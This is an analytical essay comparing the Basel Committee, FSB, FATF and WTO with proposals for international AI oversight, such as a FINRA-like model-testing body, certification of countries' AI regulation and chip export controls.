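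The first American attempt to adopt the Basel III rules, in 2023, would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 per cent, and a softer 2024 plan would have raised them by 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 regulators proposed a new package that would cut common equity requirements by 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and by 7.8 per cent for smaller ones. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to propose it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 attempt, cast the only vote against. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the final vote should come by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

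The same 2017 agreement therefore supported a 16 per cent rise and, three years later, part of a package of cuts. The Federal Reserve (2026) says its current proposal builds on the agreement, with adjustments for American conditions. Even a standard this flexible gives regulators common terms and a minimum they hesitate to go below in public. But the large jurisdictions have been watching one another, and the American delay gave the Europeans and the British a respectable reason to delay as well.

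### Who answers for the rules

Critics have long complained that unelected central bankers and supervisors settle these standards in private and then present them at home as final. In 2017 Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican in the US House of Representatives, wrote to Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, to protest that the Fed was negotiating standards abroad without transparency or authority. Critics on the left more often complain that banks have too much influence. Banks have the staff and money to comment on every technical draft, and Basel II let the largest of them use their own models.

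Events in the United States since 2023 partly rebut the charge that these networks are unaccountable. Banks and politicians objected to the regulators' proposal, the regulators withdrew it, and a new administration wrote a different one. This was a form of accountability, though it favoured the side with more lobbyists, and it also explains why the rules differ from country to country. Countries outside the Committee have a stronger grievance, since many of them adopt standards they had no vote on.

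### A stability board for AI

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) is the best-known proposal to copy this model for AI. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who runs a political-risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection. They proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate change, arms-control methods for the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the FSB, to deal with crises.

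The proposal borrows its aim from financial authorities, which try to contain threats to the whole system without choking off growth. Its term for the AI equivalent is "technoprudentialism". The board would pool expertise, look for weak points and coordinate responses when something went wrong, with support from national regulators and standard-setting bodies. It would also deal directly with the big AI companies, much as financial authorities single out banks whose failure would hurt everyone else. Because of this direct contact, a company could not escape oversight by moving its headquarters.

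The FSB is an attractive model because governments built it quickly. G20 leaders set it up in April 2009, about seven months after Lehman Brothers failed, by enlarging an existing forum, which did not require a treaty. AI companies release new models every few months, so a body whose treaty took a decade to ratify would have little to offer.

But Bremmer and Suleyman want the board to have powers the FSB lacks. They write that if somebody posts an extremely dangerous model online, the board must have "clear authority" to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. The FSB makes recommendations but cannot order its members to follow them. Those members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and they carry out the recommendations with powers their own parliaments gave them. The FSB has issued recommendations on crypto-assets and, this year, on AI inside financial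 firms. A board without such members would have nobody to carry out its decisions.

The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but its powers to supervise them are thin and irregular, far from the routine supervision that banks get. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that relies largely on voluntary measures such as audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The government can also act forcefully. In June it used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, and Anthropic temporarily disabled its two best models.

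Even a new law might not provide such supervision. Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department block a model, and only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a short list of causes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident so far has caused that much harm. A bank supervisor, by comparison, can order a bank to raise capital long before any depositor loses money.

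The idea also needs an agreed measure of risk, and AI has no equivalent of Basel's 8 per cent. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is the nearest thing to a single number, but it quickly becomes outdated as a measure. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves point out that three years after the language model GPT-3 appeared, other teams matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size.

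A defender of the board could reply that the 1988 risk weights were also crude. Negotiators agreed that a mortgage was half as risky as a company loan because half was a convenient fraction, yet the accord gave regulators a common language years before anyone could measure credit risk well. A crude measure may therefore be enough to start a network. But by 2008, banks around the world had loaded up on the same securities because the same weights let them hold little capital against them, and a crude AI measure could likewise lead every developer to overlook the same risks.

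Bremmer and Suleyman give perhaps the strongest reason for doubt. They write that AI safety depends on "the lowest common denominator", since a single badly governed country or company could let a dangerous model out. The board they propose would therefore need nearly everyone to take part, and quickly. Nine years after the 2017 agreement, about a quarter of the Basel Committee's members have still not put it into effect. The world's banks have survived that delay, but if Bremmer and Suleyman are right, a gap that large would be far too large for AI safety.

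### An American regulator that could join

The standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 could fill the American gap. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that most American stockbroking firms have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

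In Hassabis's version, companies would hand over their most advanced models up to 30 days before release so experts could test them for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The body would write the tests itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the tests revealed a major danger.

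The White House was already looking at something similar. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, though Trump had not yet seen it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's plan. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

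Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, but the companies signed the voluntary accord in September. That same month, Bessent told Congress that the large labs must not capture their regulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

If the United States created such a body, other countries' regulators would at least have an American counterpart to contact. In finance, however, the SEC sits on the FSB and FINRA does not. If the AI body were under the SEC, securities lawyers might likewise represent American AI policy abroad, unless Congress gave the body its own seat.

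Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the FINRA form reasonable but listed five problems that its designers had left open. Several affect whether the body could work inside a network. One is that regulators in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American body funded by AI companies as the judge of international standards. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments from the start and keep industry from funding whoever defines "safe".

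Independence is also a problem in domestic regulation. Companies that pay for their own evaluation have been compared with the banks that paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities before 2008. As a safeguard, FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concluded more broadly that bodies like FINRA can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

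Secrecy may be the hardest of the five for a network. Banks publish their capital ratios, so a Swedish official can check an American bank's figure and dispute it. A test showing how a model could help somebody build a pathogen is, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, itself a national security asset, and a body that held such results for every leading company would be a prime target for spies. The United States might share them with Britain, but it is very unlikely to share them with a review team that included Chinese officials, although China has sat on the Basel Committee since 2009 and its officials review other members' rules.

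The body would also depend on the companies for access, which they now grant one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies. The science of testing is also unsettled. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks, and a model can change after it has passed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise the body to certify a company's testing process and keep monitoring it, instead of certifying a model once. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks, but they can also act when its capital ratio falls below the minimum.

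## Listing countries that fall short: the Financial Action Task Force

Unlike a poor grade from the Basel Committee, which carries no penalty, a poor enough grade from FATF can put a country on the grey list or the blacklist. Banks around the world then become warier of customers there, and the money the country loses, or fears losing, gives its government a reason to change the law.

### From evaluation to list

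FATF's standards are 40 recommendations without legal force. Under them, a country should, among other things, make terrorist financing a crime, require banks to check who their customers are, and know who really owns the companies registered there.

FATF or one of nine regional bodies evaluates each country against the recommendations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes a typical team of five experts who spend about ten working days in the country. The team grades the country's laws on each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". It also grades how well the system works on 11 outcomes, from "high" to "low". The government can dispute its grades, and FATF's members settle the report at a meeting at least 27 weeks after the visit.

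A country that does badly enough then has a year to fix its main failings, as Kida and Paetzold (2021) explain in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper. If it doesn't fix them, FATF draws up an action plan with the government. The country goes on the grey list if its government commits to the plan, and on the blacklist if it refuses. At least 18 months usually pass between the visit and a listing, and FATF can extend its deadlines.

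FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list on 25 October 2024. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the country then strengthened bank supervision, gave the authorities better information on who owns companies, and investigated and prosecuted more money launderers. In June 2026 FATF judged that the country had substantially completed its action plan and arranged a visit to check, and on 30 October it took the country off the list.

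Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco came off the grey list the same day. The list had 22 names in February, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026), and now has 18. The blacklist consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Vietnam has until February 2027 to show progress.

FATF adopted the first reports of a new round of evaluations in October 2025. This round puts more weight on results than the last one did and will take nearly six years. FATF has also changed which countries it pursues. Under criteria it announced in 2024, it gives priority to countries that are members, are rich or have large financial sectors, and it generally does not pursue the least developed countries unless they pose a serious risk.

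### Banks impose most of the cost

Putting a country on the grey list does not prohibit business with it. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), a listing does not by itself require American banks to run extra checks on every customer connected to the country. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

Banks react to FATF's lists because their own supervisors can punish them for handling dirty money. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9bn, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. Many banks also use software that scores customers by country. They update the scores when FATF publishes its lists, and payments that used to go through automatically may then need a person to check them.

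Suppose a small bank in a listed country makes its dollar payments through an account at a New York bank, which earns $100,000 a year from the account. If the extra checks cost $80,000 and there is even a small chance of a large fine, the New York bank does better to close the account, however honest the small bank is. FATF asks banks not to cut off whole classes of customers, and the Finnish supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, repeats the request on its *International cooperation* page, but the banks still have to pay for the checks and any fines themselves.

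A government that imposes trade sanctions hurts its own exporters, so each government would prefer that others impose them. This problem weakens many international penalties. A FATF listing solves it because governments can leave enforcement to thousands of banks, each acting to protect itself.

### What a listing costs

Kida and Paetzold measured the loss with quarterly figures for emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors might be leaving anyway. Kida and Paetzold therefore used lasso, a statistical technique that keeps only the most useful variables, to choose among 2,842 candidates, such as American interest rates and credit ratings. They kept the variables that best predicted either capital inflows or a listing, and estimated the effect of the listing with all of these held constant.

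Inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, with a 95 per cent range of 4.6 to 10.5. The GDP in question is quarterly, which makes a large difference. For an economy of $50bn a year:

- Quarterly GDP: $50bn ÷ 4 = $12.5bn
- Lost inflows in a quarter: $12.5bn × 7.6% = $0.95bn
- Range: about $0.6bn to $1.3bn

The estimate rests on few listings, since only 0.7 per cent of the observations fell around one. It also counts FATF's older list of "non-cooperative" countries, usually called a blacklist, which ran until 2006. Lagarda and Verastegui's newer study covers 86 countries, 45 of them listed by FATF, and finds a fall of 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. That is about $0.3bn a quarter for the same economy. Including the extra money that leaves, they put the total cost at about 1.1 per cent of annual GDP, or $0.55bn.

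The study also found that inflows dropped suddenly when the list was published, by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP, which suggests that banks respond to the list itself as well as to the bad news in the evaluation. After a country came off the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the drop, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

Suppose the $50bn country could satisfy FATF by hiring 500 supervisors, investigators and registry clerks at $40,000 a year each and spending $30m on computer systems. On these invented figures, compliance would cost $50m in the first year and $20m a year after that. The lost inflows look many times larger.

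However, foreign capital is mostly loans and investments on which foreigners expect a return, not income. If each dollar would have earned the country five cents a year beyond what it paid to foreigners, losing $0.95bn in inflows costs it about $48m a year, roughly the first-year cost of reform. On the newer estimate, the loss costs it about $15m a year. A government that looked only at these sums might decide to stay on the list, but governments probably worry more about a sudden shortage of foreign currency. Kida and Paetzold warn that a vulnerable country could need an IMF loan.

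Governments respond to listing with new laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries on FATF's lists made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did. Kida and Paetzold report that she also found that listing cut the growth of bank inflows by around 15 to 16 per cent. She argues that FATF informs the markets, which then do the enforcing. Her result on laws is convincing within limits, though passing such a law is often a condition of leaving the list.

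### More law, and perhaps no less laundering

The share of countries that satisfied FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, cite these figures to support a similar system for AI, though they concede that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. The figures measure compliance, not whether laundering fell.

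Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter examined FATF's evaluations in 2014 and found very little evidence in them that the rules reduced laundering or were worth their cost. In 2020, Ronald Pol estimated that the worldwide effort takes away less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' money, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. His estimate probably understates the benefit, because it leaves out crimes deterred by the difficulty of hiding the money. Nobody has a good estimate of those.

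FATF added its grades for outcomes in 2013, partly in answer to such complaints, and the results have been poor. In October, FATF's president told reporters that evaluators had graded 84 per cent of outcomes in the least developed countries as "low", according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Some countries reform enough to leave the list but later return to it. FATF has listed Panama three times since 2000.

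The costs also fall largely on people who have not laundered money. In Lagarda and Verastegui's study, capital inflows fell by 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries and by 1.2 per cent in advanced ones. Their data cannot separate legitimate money from illicit money, but most of these flows are ordinary trade and investment. An earlier study of payment messages, which Kida and Paetzold summarise, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. Some of the missing money may move to cash couriers or crypto-assets, for which FATF has separate rules. The police can see it less easily there, so listing could make money laundering harder to detect.

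FATF's members agreed in October to introduce assessments tailored to countries with little capacity, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported. This should help, but a bank's software still checks only whether a country is on the list.

### A certificate for a country's AI oversight

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, another 2023 proposal, likewise names the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for monitoring whether countries adopt good AI rules.

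To earn a certificate under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a country might have to license the development of any model that uses more than a set amount of computing, the companies that train such models, and large data centres. The organisation would check that the country had adopted the rules and could enforce them, probably using something like FATF's 11 outcomes. National regulators would carry out the inspections, so an international inspector would not need to learn how a laboratory trains its models. Countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

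Members would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Whether trade law allows this is a separate question. A country might also have to write these trade bans into its own law to get a certificate. If one of thirty members quietly kept buying from an uncertified neighbour, it would risk its own certificate and its trade with the other 29. Most agreements require states to organise themselves to punish a cheat, but here the punishment would follow unless members organised to prevent it.

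The scheme would be harder to run than FATF's for two reasons. FATF treats a country as acceptable until it is listed, whereas the scheme would shut a country out of the market until it was certified. The scheme also relies on customs officers and export offices to impose the penalty, while in finance private banks do so. Trager and colleagues recognise that if an important market left, others might follow and the agreement could unravel.

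Evaluators would also have to agree on what to grade. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, sets out five tiers for rules on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The top tier requires rules on permissions, oversight and traceability, plus some regulatory action. The paper checks cross-border enforcement through public searches. These are a reasonable way to find out whether a rule exists, but they would miss most of what FATF's teams visit a country to learn.

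### Chips, cloud computing or markets

Countries that fall short could be denied access to chips, cloud computing or markets, and restrictions on chips are the most tested. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement that would restrict the most advanced chips to participating states, building on American export controls that began in October 2022. The controls depend on a handful of producers, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so few governments would have to agree. But a country denied new chips would keep the ones it had already bought, and could get more through smugglers.

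The United States has enough control over this lever to act without any international body. It did so in June, when a government letter led Anthropic to disable its two best models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the letter required a licence for access by any foreign person, and the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so users in allied countries lost access too. Other governments might reasonably doubt that a certificate would protect them from another such letter. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, so a country has much less reason to reform, because it may not get the chips afterwards.

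Cloud computing comes closest to banking. A few large companies rent out much of the world's computing power, keep records of their customers, and can cut a customer off within minutes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) is about using these companies as intermediaries in AI regulation. Cloud companies would need a reason to take part, as banks do because they can be fined. A cloud company might willingly drop a small country that brings in little money, but a laboratory that trains frontier models is among its best customers, and some companies, such as Google, are both.

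Market access would be the weakest of the three levers, because nobody can easily tell which goods contain AI from an uncertified country. If a French firm uses a foreign model to write part of the software in its washing machines, a customs officer in Rotterdam cannot see this. A model posted online for free never goes through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to evolve. An import ban could still work against a company that sells its model openly as a service, since regulators would know whom to block.

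### Listing a large power

FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The suspension was still in force in October 2025, according to Interfax's *FATF leaves Russia's status unchanged, removes Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa* (2025). But FATF has not blacklisted Russia over the war, and Russia was on neither the blacklist nor the grey list after the October 2026 meeting. FATF decides by consensus, and its members include China and India, which have continued to trade heavily with Russia.

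Russia was on a FATF list from June 2000 to October 2002, when it was poorer and not yet a member. Membership alone does not protect a country, though. Türkiye and South Africa, both members, were on the grey list from 2021 to 2024 and from 2023 to 2025 respectively. Countries seem to be protected by having enough allies among FATF's members, or by being too important for banks to avoid. FATF's members adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October and are due to publish it this month. Even if the grades were terrible, it is hard to imagine a bank avoiding the United States, because so many of the world's payments are in dollars.

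This is a serious difficulty for AI because most frontier laboratories are in the United States and China. America controls much of the chip supply, while China makes its own chips and has a huge domestic market. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on nuclear power or aviation. As one remedy, they suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the most advanced AI states, which would probably persuade them to join but would also let them judge their own certification.

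A list could do more about countries that have no frontier laboratory yet. A company might try to escape American or European rules by training its next model in a small state with cheap electricity and no AI regulator. That state would have to import nearly all its chips, and it would probably want foreign investment in its data centres. If the main suppliers refused to ship to uncertified countries, the state would have a strong reason to set up a regulator before the company arrived.

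## Trade agreements and their disputes: the World Trade Organization

Most countries have promised at the WTO not to close their markets at will, so the import bans that Trager and colleagues want against uncertified countries could break trade rules. The WTO also appeals to people who want an AI agreement with real penalties, because its members can take each other before a panel and, if the loser won't change its rules, lawfully raise tariffs against it.

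### An exchange of concessions

The system is based on reciprocity, with each state opening its market in exchange for others opening theirs. Suppose Brazil caps its tariff on Japanese cars and Japan caps its tariff on Brazilian beef. Brazil's ranchers then have a reason to defend the deal against Brazilian carmakers, who would prefer less competition. Both countries must generally offer the same caps to every other WTO member, so Uruguay's ranchers gain too.

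If Brazil breaks its promise on cars, Japan can ask to withdraw concessions worth as much as the trade it has lost, for instance by raising tariffs on Brazilian beef or shoes. The two amounts have to match, to keep a dispute over cars from growing into a trade war. Countries don't exchange concessions like these in human rights treaties, so those treaties rely on reports, monitoring and complaints from individuals, as Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*.

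### Seven years over a meat label

From March 2009 an American law required most food shops to tell customers which countries their meat came from. Much American beef and pork comes from animals born in Canada or Mexico, so slaughterhouses had to track foreign animals and keep them separate from American ones. The law still allowed imports, but the cheapest way to comply was to buy only American animals.

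Canada and Mexico had already asked for consultations in 2008, the compulsory first step in which the two sides try to settle. When talks failed, the case went to a panel, usually three trade experts chosen for the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* describes what followed. In November 2011 the panel found that the law treated imported livestock less favourably than American livestock, and that the labels did not properly inform shoppers. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, which in June 2012 upheld the finding on livestock but reversed the one on information. The United States could still try to inform shoppers, but not by this method, which made slaughterhouses record far more information than the labels gave.

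The United States had until 23 May 2013 to comply. Its new rule required labels to show where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and banned mixing meat of different origins. The rule gave shoppers more information but made foreign animals even more expensive to handle. A compliance panel ruled against it in October 2014, and the Appellate Body did the same in May 2015.

Canada and Mexico then asked to retaliate, seeking $2.2bn and $713m a year respectively (Bangor Daily News, 2015). On 7 December 2015 arbitrators allowed about $781m and $228m, roughly a third of the amount requested, largely because they counted lost exports but not the lower prices ranchers were getting at home. It was still the second-largest retaliation the WTO had ever authorised, as Bown and Brewster note in *US–COOL Retaliation*. Congress repealed the beef and pork rules eleven days after the award, and Canada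 and Mexico never had to impose the tariffs.

The threat clearly helped, but repeal also had support in Washington. The Department of Agriculture had estimated the first-year cost of the labels at $2.6bn and expected only small benefits, and the House of Representatives had voted for repeal in June. The case also took seven years, long enough for several generations of frontier AI models to become obsolete. Ranchers got nothing for the sales they lost in the meantime, because WTO remedies apply only to the future.

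### When a safety rule is a trade barrier

The labels broke the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers all kinds of product rules, including those for plugs and packaging. They also broke an older rule against treating imports worse than similar domestic goods (Carlson, 2016, *United States*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna failed the same kind of test, though a later version passed.

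Under the agreement, a government that writes a product rule has three main duties. It must notify other members of a draft that could significantly affect trade, and give them time to comment. It must base the rule on an international standard where a suitable one exists, though it may be stricter for a good reason, such as safety or the environment. The rule must also restrict trade no more than its aim requires, and a rule that follows the international standard is presumed to meet this requirement unless shown otherwise.

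The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health works the same way but requires more evidence. A government that goes beyond the international standard needs a scientific justification, normally a risk assessment. It can act provisionally when the science is incomplete, if it keeps looking for better evidence. The European Union lost a case under this agreement in 1998 over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, because its risk assessments did not support the ban. The United States and Canada then retaliated with tariffs on about $117m and C$11m of European goods a year. The EU kept its ban and years later settled by letting in more hormone-free beef.

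Notification would be the easiest of these duties to apply to AI, and some governments already notify the WTO of their AI rules. It takes little effort and lets foreign companies see a rule while it can still be changed. A demand for scientific proof would be much harder to meet because the worst accidents people fear from frontier models have not happened. A government that wanted to prevent one would have to rely on the provisional clause or something like it.

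Both agreements also apply only to goods. A company that sells access to a model over the internet is selling a service. The WTO's treaty on services has looser rules on regulation and binds each country mainly in the industries it has agreed to open.

### Does membership raise trade?

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues found that only trade and finance treaties worked fairly consistently, yet economists have argued for twenty years over whether the WTO, the largest trade regime, increases trade at all. They usually use the gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They then check whether pairs of WTO members trade more than predicted.

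In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found that WTO membership made little or no difference to trade. Wei and Subramanian, in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly* (2007), estimated that the WTO and its predecessor had increased world trade by about 120 per cent, or $8 trillion in 2003. The gain depended on what each country did with its membership, whom it negotiated with and which products the talks covered. In 2019 Mario Larch and three colleagues reported on VoxEU that membership had raised trade between members by 171 per cent, and trade between members and non-members by 88 per cent. The published version, *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), lowered these estimates to 140 and 72 per cent.

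Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare trade with different things. Suppose a country joins the WTO and lowers its tariffs for all countries, as new members often do. Before it joins, its people buy $80bn of goods from local firms, $10bn from WTO members and $10bn from non-members. Afterwards they buy $60bn from local firms, $20bn from members and $20bn from non-members.

- Imports from members: $10bn to $20bn, up 100%
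- Imports from non-members: $10bn to $20bn, up 100%
- Imports from members per dollar of local goods: 10/80 = 0.125 to 20/60 = 0.333, up 167%

A study that compares trade with members and trade with non-members finds that both doubled and concludes that membership had no effect, but a study that also counts domestic sales finds a rise of 167 per cent. The figures from Larch and colleagues are large partly because they count domestic sales. They leave out the knock-on changes in prices and incomes, so they do not mean that the WTO more than doubled members' total trade.

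Statistical controls can also hide the effect of WTO membership on trade. Many gravity models include a separate control for each country in each year, to absorb things like recessions and wars. These controls also absorb much of the effect of a country joining the WTO and cutting its tariffs for everyone, because that too is a change in one country in one year. Some economists still side with Rose. *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?* (Esteve‑Pérez, Gil‑Pareja and Llorca‑Vivero, 2019) used newer methods on a large dataset and found no positive effect.

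Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, pooled 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. On average, trade between members was 23 per cent higher, or about 50 per cent higher after they adjusted for differences in study methods, especially whether a study counted domestic sales. Larch is also an author of this paper, so its preference for his method is unsurprising, but there is a good reason for it. Some of the increase probably came from governments opening their economies, which they would have done without joining the WTO.

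WTO membership probably raises trade by roughly a third to a half. These studies measure the combined effect of tariff cuts and rules, so they don't isolate the dispute system's contribution. Campos and colleagues also found that the effect was two to three times as large for farm goods and manufactures as for services, the form in which companies sell most AI.

### Who complies, and who never sues

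Few disputes go as far as the one over meat labels. Members had filed about 500 complaints by the end of 2015, and Bown and Brewster count the meat label case as only the twelfth in which arbitrators had to set the size of the retaliation. This suggests that most governments that lose a case either comply or settle.

WTO members tend to bring cases they can win. Kucik, in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, compiled 25 years of data and found that the accused government loses 92 per cent of the time. Some losing governments take decades to comply. At a WTO meeting in early 2026, the United States was still giving status reports on a copyright ruling from 2000, and the EU on a 2006 ruling about genetically modified crops, according to the WTO's *Members consider request for panel to examine Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

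The poorest countries hardly use the system. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, found that the least developed countries made up about 22 per cent of the members but had filed only one complaint in two decades, by Bangladesh against Indian duties on its batteries, which India dropped. Lawyers are expensive, and a poor country may fear losing aid if it sues a rich one. Reich adds that retaliation is a weak threat from a small economy. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators let it withhold concessions worth $21m a year, but the United States kept its restrictions. This case may be a better guide to AI than the one about cattle, since it involved a small state, a large one and a service sold over the internet.

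### A court of appeal without judges

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. It needs three judges for each case, and the United States had blocked every appointment until only one judge was left. American officials complained that the Appellate Body treated its old rulings as binding precedent and created duties that no government had agreed to. Kucik's data give this complaint some support, since the Appellate Body followed its own precedent 77 per cent of the time and extended it 10 per cent. The data give less support to the claim that the system was biased against the United States, which lost 89 per cent of the cases against it, slightly below the average.

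A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the ruling then never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again* (Moroses, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States and its few supporters blocked the appointment of new judges for the 98th time. The WTO's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures* reports that 130 members back the proposal to fill the seats.

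Some WTO members have set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear the appeals. It has 61 members and has settled two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Its members include China and the EU but not the United States. The announcement also reports 22 new disputes in two years, a yearly rate about half the earlier one. In five recent disputes the parties accepted the panel's report without an appeal, and in eight others they settled among themselves, so the stages before appeal still help resolve disputes.

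The rest of the organisation is not working much better. When the United States raised its tariffs far above its WTO ceilings in 2025, most of its trading partners bargained instead of retaliating. The General Council met for two days in October 2026 and decided nothing, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026). Members have also let a moratorium lapse that had barred customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, since 1998. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that at the October meeting the United States criticised the WTO's head for formally accepting an agreement on electronic commerce that only some members had negotiated, and the EU defended her.

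Reform talks continue on four tracks: decision-making, development, fair competition and the organisation's purpose. The WTO (2026) reported a shift towards more substantive discussion. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), however, the talks have produced many ideas but little prospect of agreement so far.

### A disputes panel for AI

In its 2025 report on AI governance, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, argues for copying the WTO's dispute settlement. It says no authority can settle cross-border AI disputes quickly, and it proposes binding mediation and arbitration for governments, companies, researchers and the public. It cites the WTO as a model of clear rules, open procedure and enforceable rulings, though it accepts that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions. But it praises the WTO's system as its founders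 designed it, and the Appellate Body had been unable to hear appeals for nearly six years when the report was published.

A dispute procedure like the WTO's could help an AI agreement survive a suspected breach, which is a better argument for the idea than the WTO's current health. Suppose two states agree to test frontier models before release, and one suspects the other of skipping the tests. Without a procedure, it can only ignore the breach or withdraw. A panel could establish what happened and allow a limited penalty. The procedure would need new rules on who can sue, because only governments can bring a case at the WTO. Arbitration between companies and states exists, but a tobacco company used it to challenge Uruguay's health rules.

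Much of the harm people fear from AI is not lost trade, which is a serious problem for reciprocity. Arbitrators could estimate how many cattle Canada had failed to sell. But if a model from one country helps criminals shut down hospitals in another, no exports are lost, and the victim can't usefully respond by dropping its own safety tests. The treaty could still let the victim raise tariffs, but somebody would have to choose the amount. If skipping a test creates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $50bn, the matching penalty is $500m. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is $5m, and nobody knows how to tell which estimate is right. AI safety looks more like disarmament, where, as Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues observe, every state has an interest in each of the others keeping its word. Disarmament treaties therefore use inspections.

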